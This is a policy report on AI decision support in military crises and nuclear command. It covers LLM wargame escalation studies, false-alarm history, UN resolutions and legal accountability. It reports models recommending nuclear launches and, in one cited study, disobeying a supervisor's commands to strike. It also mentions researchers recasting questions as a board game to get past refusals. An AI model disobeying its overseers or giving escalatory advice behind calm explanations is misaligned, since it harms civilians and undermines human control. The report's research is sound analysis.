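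League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but did not get them at first. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let the players set their own goals. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided even the demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

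League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered. Even if they are right, the finding is not very reassuring for decision support, because a military staff that asks software for courses of action almost always tells it what the action should achieve. Real use would therefore resemble the version that ended in nuclear strikes.

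Models may also escalate because of their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts seldom appear in the training data. This explanation is plausible and compatible with League and Dawson's, since a model might draw on that literature mainly when someone tells it to win.

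*The Prompt War* (2025) argues that escalation patterns in long games between AI systems are too complex to trace to simple causes, so these games are a poor way to find out why the systems escalate. As a better test, League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only the objective and the format of the moves. This would cost little, and it should be done before more news stories claim that AI is prone to violence.

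Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect a model's advice as much as the objective it is given. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The study ran each version of the scenario 30 times with each model. The prompt included the leaders' expectation of a win but no mention of civilians. In the version where the state was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also included an instruction to do all analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent.

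Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of the language. Launching guaranteed victory at no risk, so these recommendations may just reflect good play. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A real staff might therefore get a refusal, or might rephrase its question until the model answered.

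### How the earlier experiments compare

Public concern that decision support could escalate a crisis began largely with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The countries could choose from 27 actions, each with an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models tested showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. These rare strikes weigh heavily in the scores, since one nuclear strike cancels out 30 offers of peace talks.

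*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers first had them simulate a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's actions.

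The models in those studies, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long obsolete, but better reasoning does not seem to have removed the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 12 later models, some designed to reason at length, behaved in similar ways and sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. The testing has improved most. Researchers now use real countries as well as invented ones, repeat each question and shuffle the options, so they can tell a consistent tendency from a single odd answer. Newer models have since replaced those tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, and the percentages may not apply to the newer models.

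### What such games can show

Panda and Reddie object that a game between language models shows how language models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. Their objection is a good reason not to use these games to predict what presidents will do, but it matters less for decision support, where the models' recommendations are part of what is being studied.

A common complaint about these simulations is that they have no real stakes, which is also true of human wargames. The 1983 US wargame Proud Prophet, played by humans, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange (European Leadership Network, *Play to prevent*, 2025). League and Dawson add that games give human players a strong bias toward action. But a person who plays recklessly in a game would have something to lose in a real crisis and a model would not, so in that respect the simulations may represent an AI adviser more faithfully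 than they represent a human leader.

A bigger limitation is that none of these experiments tested whether leaders follow a model's advice. In the games of Payne and of Rivera and colleagues, whatever the model chose took effect at once. Jensen and colleagues and Touchent cast the model as an adviser, but nobody received the advice. The experiments measure how often a model gives escalatory advice, but the danger in practice also depends on how often a leader who would otherwise have held back follows it. In November 2025 NATO defense attachés played a game, described in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), in which an AI acted as their adversary rather than their staff. An experiment that put teams of officers in the same crisis and gave only some of them an AI adviser would be far more informative than another tournament between models.

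Comparisons with people are also weaker evidence than they look. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that groups of graduate students had used in four simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. But a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to AI.

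The models' choices became significantly more severe between the rounds, but their explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation. An officer who read only the explanation might not notice how much more severe the recommendation had become. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers, so it is unclear whether experts given the same options would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models.

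These results support the conclusion that language models can give escalatory advice, and that the advice can change for reasons unrelated to the crisis, but do not establish that a government using such a model would be more likely to go to war.

### How small risks accumulate

Even a reliable system can become dangerous if it gets enough chances to fail. Imagine two forces that meet 500 times at sea or in the air during a long standoff, with a 0.1 percent chance each time that a misreading sets off an unintended clash. The chance of at least one clash in n encounters, each with probability p, is

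1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of getting through one encounter without a clash is 0.999, and the chance of getting through all 500 is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. That leaves about a 39 percent chance of at least one clash.

A required pause, in which a person checks the system's reading before anyone acts, could reduce this risk. If the check catches 80 percent of the errors that would have led to a clash, the risk per encounter falls to 0.02 percent and the total risk to about 10 percent. If half the encounters unfold too quickly for a pause, the total is about 26 percent. A checker who sees only what the system displays might catch just one error in ten. The total would then be about 36 percent even if every encounter allowed a pause, so the pause helps little without independent information. Its benefit also disappears if faster systems lead the two forces to meet five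 times as often, because 2,500 encounters at 0.02 percent bring the total back to 39 percent.

The formula treats the encounters as independent, which is a strong assumption when the same forces meet in the same waters with the same software. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the software has a flaw that raises the risk to 1 percent per encounter, and that without the flaw there is no risk. The average risk per encounter is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one clash over 500 encounters is now only about 10 percent. If the flaw exists, a clash is almost certain and the two forces should expect about five, and a government that might survive one accident by apologizing might not survive five in a row.

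A near miss may also make crews quicker to fire next time, which would push the total above 39 percent, or it may lead both sides to keep their distance. All these inputs are invented, since no force publishes such a rate. States have also often clashed without going to war. The example mainly shows why a good record over a few dozen encounters is poor evidence that a system is safe for a long standoff.

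### When better analysis calms a crisis

The same tools could make war less likely. Governments have often feared attacks that nobody was planning, and software that combines satellite images with intercepts might show that an opponent's troops are going home. It might also save leaders hours of waiting for a briefing. Panda and Reddie see a use for language models in helping human players in wargames think through an adversary's likely responses. A military staff could use them the same way in a crisis, to catch a plan that looks good tactically but would be a political disaster.

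*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) provides the most direct experimental support. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each treatment. Asking the model to write down thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 percent. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

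Their results show that escalation is not built into every model, but also that an instruction can easily change a model's advice. A staff under orders to win could write the opposite prompt, and it would probably work too. The study also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, which matters because restraint can invite pressure. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 reliably signaled and practiced restraint, and the opposing models learned that they could escalate safely. GPT-5.2 lost all of those games, though the rules rewarded escalation.

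Analysis can calm a crisis only if it is right about unusual cases, because a crisis is by definition unusual. League and Dawson found a discouraging sign in some Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. The models Payne tested usually predicted their opponents well in open-ended games but could be badly wrong near a deadline. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 struck.

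Leaders must also be as willing to believe reassurance as warnings. This is hard because a leader who ignores a true warning may lose a war, while one who acts on a false alarm can say that it was better to be safe. Leaders must also use the time that better software saves them to think, because using it to act before the other side does would only bring the crisis on sooner.

The LessWrong critique suggests letting AI veto or slow an escalation but never start one. This would rule out the worst advice, and the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found would do less harm because a wrong answer could only cause delay. But delay is also harmful if an attack is real, and an opponent who learned how to trigger the veto could exploit it.

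Better analysis is most likely to calm a crisis when both governments have it and neither can use it to disarm the other. James Johnson, a security researcher at the University of Aberdeen quoted by Jacobs, thinks AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats more credible. But software that shows one country exactly where its rival's missiles are may reassure that country while terrifying the rival, which then has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed.

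## Nuclear command and the promise of human control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry decisions about nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing its missiles to a first strike wants to detect an attack, decide and send an order before the missiles are hit. NC3 must also prevent any launch the leader did not order. These two aims conflict, because arrangements that make a launch quick and certain also leave less opportunity to stop a mistaken one.

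### Where AI could enter

A January 2026 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the main functions of these systems as situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and the execution of commands. It defines AI as software trained on large datasets, which excludes software that follows pre-programmed rules. The debate depends on this distinction, because computers have processed missile warnings automatically for decades.

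AI could first enter nuclear command through sensor analysis. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars detect objects in flight, and a trained model might be better than older software at telling a missile from a fire or a reflection. If the model makes a mistake, data from a different kind of sensor can still contradict it.

Attack assessment combines the sensor reports into a judgment about whether an attack is under way, how large it is and where it is heading. Errors are probably most dangerous at this stage, because the leader acts on the assessment and never sees the raw data. If the satellites detect launches but the radars detect nothing, an officer who sees both reports has a reason to doubt the warning. An officer shown only a combined score of 85 percent may not know that the reports conflict.

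Using software to plan nuclear options is riskier in a crisis than in peacetime. Staff prepare most options in peacetime, when they have months to check what the software drafts. If they asked for new options during a crisis, they would have little time to notice the kind of inconsistent advice that language models gave in simulations.

Software that routes messages through damaged networks cannot easily create a false order, because codes authenticate the real ones. A failure would more likely delay or block an order. That is also dangerous, because a leader who doubts that an order will get through later has a reason to send it early. The Soviet Union responded to this fear by building Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. According to the journalist David Hoffman, its designers considered full automation but left the last step to a few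 officers in a bunker.

Maintenance is the safest use. A model that predicts which part will fail can learn from many real failures, and technicians can check its predictions by inspecting the part. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train and test an attack-assessment model mostly on simulations. RSIS warns that such a model might perform well in simulations but poorly in actual operations, and that an adversary could corrupt the training data to make the model ignore certain threats.

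### The minutes after a warning

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, made the best-known estimates of how long a US president would have to respond to an attack. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. One fired from a submarine in the western Atlantic could reach Washington in about 12 minutes.

Satellites detect a missile's engines within about a minute of launch. Warning crews then have about three minutes to report how confident they are that the attack is real. If they cannot rule it out, officers bring the president into an emergency conference, where the briefing on options may last only 30 seconds. Once the president has decided and confirmed their identity with a code, it takes about five minutes to transmit the order and launch the land-based missiles.

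Those steps take nine and a half minutes in total, which leaves about 20 minutes to think if the missile comes from Russia and two and a half if it comes from the submarine. The real figures would be lower, because staff must also find the president, connect the call and allow a margin for the missiles to get clear of their silos. Blair thought a president would have 12 minutes at most and possibly far fewer. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had six.

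AI could give the leader more of this time. If software cut the crews' assessment from three minutes to one, the president's time in the submarine case would rise from two and a half minutes to four and a half. But the extra two minutes would come from the officers whose job is to question the warning. They know the sensors and can call the radar sites, but a president who has just been woken up can do neither. Giving the president more time this way could therefore make it less likely that anyone catches an error.

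AI might also add hours of warning before a launch, for instance by detecting in satellite images that mobile launchers have left their bases. However, such movements would be evidence of preparation, which is much weaker than evidence of an attack, and a government that put its own forces on alert in response might alarm the other side.

A leader can gain far more time by deciding not to launch until warheads have exploded. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all have missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea, so they could retaliate after an attack. But by then the attack might have destroyed land-based missiles and killed the leader. A government unwilling to accept those risks will be short of time however good its software is.

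### What doubt contributed in 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense command and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radar stations directly, found that they had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false.

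The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, was harder to resolve. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance, so Petrov had nothing to check the warning against. He reported a malfunction. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

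The officers in 1979 had independent information and the time to use it. Petrov had neither, and relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. He admitted he had been far from certain. His reasoning would also have failed against a small attack intended to disable the Soviet command, so the case does not prove that human intuition is reliable. Petrov also could not have launched anything himself. Other officers and the political leadership would have had to believe the warning too, and they might have waited for radar to confirm it.

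Neither system used machine learning, and better software might have prevented both alarms. A program that compared the warning screens with the radar data would have shown the apparent attack in 1979 to be false at once. A modern image model might have recognized the sunlight in 1983, but only if its developers had anticipated that rare alignment of satellite, sun and cloud. But Petrov doubted the system partly because it was new and had faults, and he might have believed one with no history of errors.

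Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.1 percent chance of a real attack in any year and that the warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years. If the system never misses an attack, about 1 percent of its alarms are real. AI that cut false alarms to one a century would raise this to about 9 percent, so disbelieving an alarm would still usually be right.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be a hundred times higher. Half of the old system's alarms would then be real, compared with about 91 percent of the new system's. A leader would have good reason to believe the new system's alarms, but would be wrong to do so about one time in eleven. The new system gives a tenth as many false alarms, so the danger falls only if leaders are less than ten times as likely to act on each one. RSIS expects automation bias among operators under pressure, though none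 of the experiments described earlier tested warning crews.

### Who has promised what

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement is notable because China seldom accepts any commitment about its nuclear forces that the United States has also made. However, it is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or include any means of checking it. Biden left office two months later, and it is unclear whether Donald Trump's administration considers itself committed to the statement. The General Assembly took note of it in December 2025, in a resolution that neither country voted for.

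The three Western nuclear powers had already gone further. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised that humans would continue to control and take part in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of that year included a similar promise. Britain has also promised that humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems use.

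The word "informing" makes this promise much stronger than the one made in Lima, because it should cover the assessment that reaches the leader. But a government could claim to meet it by having an officer watch the screen while software does the assessing. The protection it gives depends on whether that officer sees the separate sensor reports and has the authority to call the assessment wrong.

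On October 19, 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that India supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, 2026). The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* adds that Tewari repeated India's policy of no first use and offered to turn it into a multilateral legal arrangement. A country that plans to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation can wait longer before deciding, so a promise of human control probably constrains India less than it would a country that keeps the option of launching on warning.

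All these promises rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. This is valuable because a leader who fears a surprise attack may be tempted to build such a machine. The promises do much less to prevent a launch based on a false warning. If Soviet leaders had believed the satellites in 1983 and ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision, as the promise made in Lima requires.

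### Resolution 80/23

The General Assembly first took up the subject in a separate resolution in 2025, on a proposal from Mexico. The preamble of that resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), explicitly names the danger of false warnings, citing shorter times for action, distorted decision-making, and misleading outputs that could lead to accidental or unauthorized use.

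In the operative paragraphs, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this and ensuring that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out those policies, and calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The resolution is not binding. Mexico's representative stressed that it created no new process and cost nothing.

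The vote on December 1, 2025, was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution. Forty-four states without nuclear weapons did not support it either, with 41 abstaining and three voting against. The broader resolution on military AI received 49 more votes in favor that day, and neither France nor Britain opposed it, which suggests that they objected specifically to the nuclear text.

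Russia explained its opposition before the committee vote, in a speech recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider strategic balance, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it. It also called the resolution premature, saying that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to different readings.

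The point about definitions is sound. Switzerland, which voted in favor, also thought the text did not adequately address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. But the lack of definitions is a better reason to negotiate them than to vote against a resolution that calls for common understandings. Russia's preference for talks among nuclear-armed states is easier to defend, since only those states can change their systems. Such talks would, however, exclude countries that would suffer from a mistake they had no part in.

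France, Britain and the United States gave a different reason. According to RSIS, they objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. The preamble does welcome AI that could help with verification, transparency and disarmament, but it does not mention better warning, the benefit most relevant to nuclear command. Some governments less opposed to the text agreed. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Australia voted yes but wanted more balance, and that Japan abstained because of the need to weigh risks against opportunities.

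A missing sentence about benefits probably doesn't fully explain the three votes against. The three governments had promised human control over actions critical to a nuclear decision, while the Assembly demanded it over nuclear command systems as a whole. It also wanted them to report on how they carried out the policy. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers were guarding against new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. That would explain why they opposed a text that quotes their own promises with approval.

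According to RSIS, China abstained for reasons similar to those of the Western states that voted no. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks from AI outside command systems and ignored how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run their systems and what they disclose about them. The second complaint is understandable, since a country with a smaller arsenal than its main rival's may depend more on secrecy for protection. India's reasons for abstaining are less clear, but its October 2026 statement at least shows that it does not object to humans making the decision.

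Some supporters also had reservations. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text to win over the nuclear powers, who had "turn[ed] their back" anyway. Egypt's description of the vote is fair, though the concessions may have won support from other states. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

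The resolution placed the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. As of early December, it was unclear whether a successor resolution had come to a vote. On November 3, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative but mentioned no result, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). Velasco said the initiative aims to ensure that AI never makes the decision to use weapons of mass destruction. His description is easier to explain than the resolution's text, but it leaves out control over the systems that inform the decision.

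At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned specifically about AI in early-warning systems. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

### Three possible commitments

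A commitment that a human will make the final decision is the easiest to obtain. The United States, China, Britain, France and India have already expressed some version of it, and it doesn't require them to give up any system they are known to have. A joint statement by all nine nuclear-armed states would still be useful, particularly if it covered delegated and automatic arrangements like Perimeter. The main weakness of such a commitment is that it applies at the last step, when the leader may have a few minutes to decide and a single assessment to rely on.

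A ban on AI in attack assessment would address the more likely danger but would be much harder to agree on. Governments would have to distinguish trained models from the automatic processing that warning systems already do, and decide whether a model that cleans up a radar signal is part of the assessment. They would also give up improvements that might prevent another false alarm like the one in 1983. And because outsiders can hardly inspect a warning center's software, a government that suspected its rival of cheating might conclude that complying was too dangerous.

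A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. States could allow AI to analyze sensor data but require that at least one warning channel work without it, and that the officers who assess an attack see each sensor's report separately. In 1979 the officers rejected the warning because they could consult the sensors directly, and the rule would keep that possible. A state could adopt it alone without making its forces more vulnerable. It would help less in a case like Petrov's, where the second sensor could not yet detect anything. It would also slow the assessment, so a military that plans to launch before impact might resist it.

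Disclosing national policy, as the resolution urges, could reduce the fear that a rival has automated its response and give other governments something definite to ask about, though it would not directly stop a false alarm. A detailed description of how warnings are assessed could help an attacker deceive the system, but a general statement of who must confirm a warning, and from how many independent sources, would reveal much less.

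The resolution is also ambiguous about which states should disclose. It addresses "nuclear-weapon States," which under the Non-Proliferation Treaty means only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could therefore argue that the request does not apply to them, although their missiles would reach their neighbors sooner than Russian missiles would reach Washington.

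Of the three measures, requiring a human final decision would add the least to what governments have already promised. The narrower rule on assessment would probably prevent more accidents, but several governments are unlikely to accept it while they refuse even to discuss their systems at the UN. Disclosure is the more realistic next step, provided governments state what people must check before a warning reaches the leader. Other countries would learn little from a policy that only repeats that a human will decide.

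## What existing law and national rules require

The law of armed conflict already applies to AI decision support, and hardly anyone claims that using software exempts an army from it. Governments that see no need for a new agreement can cite this, but it is a sufficient answer only if the law specifies what an officer should do with a recommendation and national rules cover whatever the law leaves out.

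### Three duties and one strike

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions most fully. The United States and Israel never ratified it, but both accept versions of all three duties as customary law. The protocol's main precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack," which means people, so an army cannot defend itself against a charge by blaming its software.

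Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a strike that is a useful test of existing law and national rules. Software has nominated a group of concealed vehicles as a target, the vehicles are about to leave, and the only munition close enough has a larger blast radius than the one first proposed.

Distinction means that the commander may attack the vehicles only if they contribute effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. The screen shows a confidence level of, say, 90 percent, but the law sets no number at which doubt ends. The figure could mean that nine in ten similar nominations proved correct in tests, or it could be a raw score that nobody has compared with real outcomes. An officer who doesn't know which has to go back to the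 images and intercepts.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can help predict the harm, but there is no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. An estimate of four civilian deaths from the larger munition could mean that four people almost certainly live beside the site, or that there is a 10 percent chance that 40 people are sheltering in a cellar. A commander might reasonably approve one strike and refuse the other, even though the average is the same. The military advantage must also be reassessed, because vehicles that are leaving may matter more or less than vehicles that are staying. In the memo's case the software updates its estimate of the harm, but nothing suggests that it reassesses the advantage.

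The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The analyst in the example asked only for weapons that could be used at once, which ruled out a smaller munition that might have arrived in 20 minutes, but somebody has to ask whether the force can wait that long.

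Better software can make this duty stricter. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that is supposed to search the intelligence for contrary evidence in seconds. If it works, a commander who has it can hardly claim there was no time to run it.

### Whether the software needs legal review

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) identifies open legal questions for Danish defense officials, including whether this requirement covers decision support.

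The wording favors a broad reading, since "means or method" must cover something beyond "weapon." A tool that influences which building a force attacks can affect the people inside more than the type of bomb does. On this basis, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require reviews of such software.

One argument against requiring weapons review is that the software injures nobody by itself. Armies do not put maps, binoculars or staff officers through such review, and if every tool that informs an attack required it, lawyers would have to review weather forecasts too. A tool that ranks targets is also hardly ever unlawful in itself, because its lawfulness depends largely on how people use it.

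Limiting review to software that nominates targets or estimates the harm from a particular attack would answer the worry about weather forecasts. Article 36 also partly answers the objection about use. It covers "some or all circumstances," so a reviewer could test whether the intended users, with the time they will really have, end up approving civilian sites. The case for review therefore seems stronger than the case against it, but the law is unsettled, and a government that rejects review breaks no clear rule.

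Whether equipment is classified as a weapon can affect how closely lawyers review it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, while equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, does not need extensive review. Hegseth later reissued the guidance with a correction (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), and it is unclear whether the correction affected this rule. The memo does not concern targeting software in general, but lawyers who applied the same distinction elsewhere would probably treat a target-nomination tool like a sensor and not review it extensively.

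Even when a state is willing to review a system, the review can quickly go out of date. A warhead may stay the same for decades, but a supplier can replace a language model within months without changing the interface. The new model might rank the same targets differently, which would make the earlier review of little use. A force could keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after each change, which would take little effort once the cases existed. Article 36 does not clearly require this for every software update, and it does not require a state to publish its findings.

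### How far a commander may rely on it

International courts judge an attack by the information available at the time, not by hindsight. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Lawyers call this the reasonable commander standard. It excuses some honest mistakes, but it does not protect an officer who ignored a photograph that contradicted their assessment.

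Commanders have always relied on work they did not check. An intelligence officer's reasoning is partly hidden from them, as an AI system's is, and nobody expects a general to redo it. If fair tests showed that a system misidentified fewer civilian sites than the staff did, it might even be unreasonable for a commander to refuse to use it.

This is a good argument when such tests exist and resemble the operation at hand. A success rate from desert fighting is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a city. A commander should also ask what share of the system's nominations are correct, because a system that classifies 99 percent of a population correctly can still produce a list that is half civilian. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the legal standard. Without that information, a commander's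 only reason to trust a recommendation is that the force issued the software.

An army could not function if officers distrusted all their equipment, and that may be reason enough to trust target nominations. But trust in ordinary equipment comes from a long record of corrected errors, and most forces have no comparable record for target nominations. Users usually notice when a radio is faulty, whereas a commander may never find out that a strike killed the wrong person.

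The standard could also weaken gradually, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on what competent commanders normally do. If most forces came to approve nominations in a minute, a court might accept a minute as normal, even though no government had agreed to change the law.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose a developer trains an image model that confuses ambulances with troop carriers. The supplier knows the error is common in cities but does not tell the army. An operator accepts a target nomination without opening the video, a commander approves it in half a minute, and twelve civilians die.

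The state's responsibility is the simplest to establish. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations, so nobody has to work out which of the four was most at fault. But the strike must have violated the law, and one based on a reasonable mistake may not have. The victims' families will also rarely find a court that can hear a claim against a foreign government for its conduct in war.

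Criminal responsibility is much harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is not enough, and the operator and the commander both believed they were attacking troops. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. The developer did not know that this attack would happen. The supplier's silence seems more culpable, but US courts often shield military contractors from lawsuits over products built to government specifications.

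Critics call this a responsibility gap. The best reason to doubt that AI created it is an accident from 1999. During NATO's air campaign, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target because it believed a Yugoslav arms agency was there, and the databases that should have revealed the error were out of date. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had misinformed them. The United States paid compensation and the CIA dismissed one officer, but nobody stood trial.

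This gap predates AI, but AI could widen it by adding contributors and making it harder to reconstruct what each of them did. The CIA could at least trace the nomination to particular people. If an AI agent had nominated the target of a strike, investigators would need a record of which sources it used, which model was running, and what each reviewer saw.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that one named person in the chain of command be accountable for every engagement in which AI helped to generate the target. This would discourage people from assuming that somebody else had checked. However, if the named officer has 30 seconds to review the target and no access to the sources, the rule only determines in advance who will take the blame. The proposal makes sense together with their demand, in the same memo, that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, which would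 slow targeting considerably. Forces could also discipline the senior officers who set the review time or the minimum score for a target. Discipline does not require proof of criminal intent, and those officers often have more influence over the result than the operator.

### Whether the law already requires human control

Diplomats in the talks on autonomous weapons use the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to mean that how much control people need to exercise depends on the situation. A ship's guns firing at missiles over empty sea need less supervision than a drone over a town. Governments disagree about whether such control is already a legal duty.

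Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that existing law requires human control. No treaty mentions it, but they argue that people have the legal duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions, and that people cannot carry out these duties if they are unable to foresee or limit what a system will do. The United States considers human control good practice, but holds that the law prohibits certain attacks and leaves states to choose how to avoid them. More manual control does not always protect civilians better, since a frightened gunner may do them more harm than a guided weapon would.

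US policy requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," as quoted in WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The standard has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left it vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

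If the law already requires control, the duty binds even states that would never sign a new treaty, and a government can't abandon it just by changing its policy, as it could if control were only good practice. This argument is slightly awkward for Austria and Pakistan, which also want a new treaty, because an opponent can ask why they need one. They can fairly reply that general duties often need detailed rules. For example, the ban on indiscriminate attacks already applied to landmines when states agreed on how to mark and record minefields.

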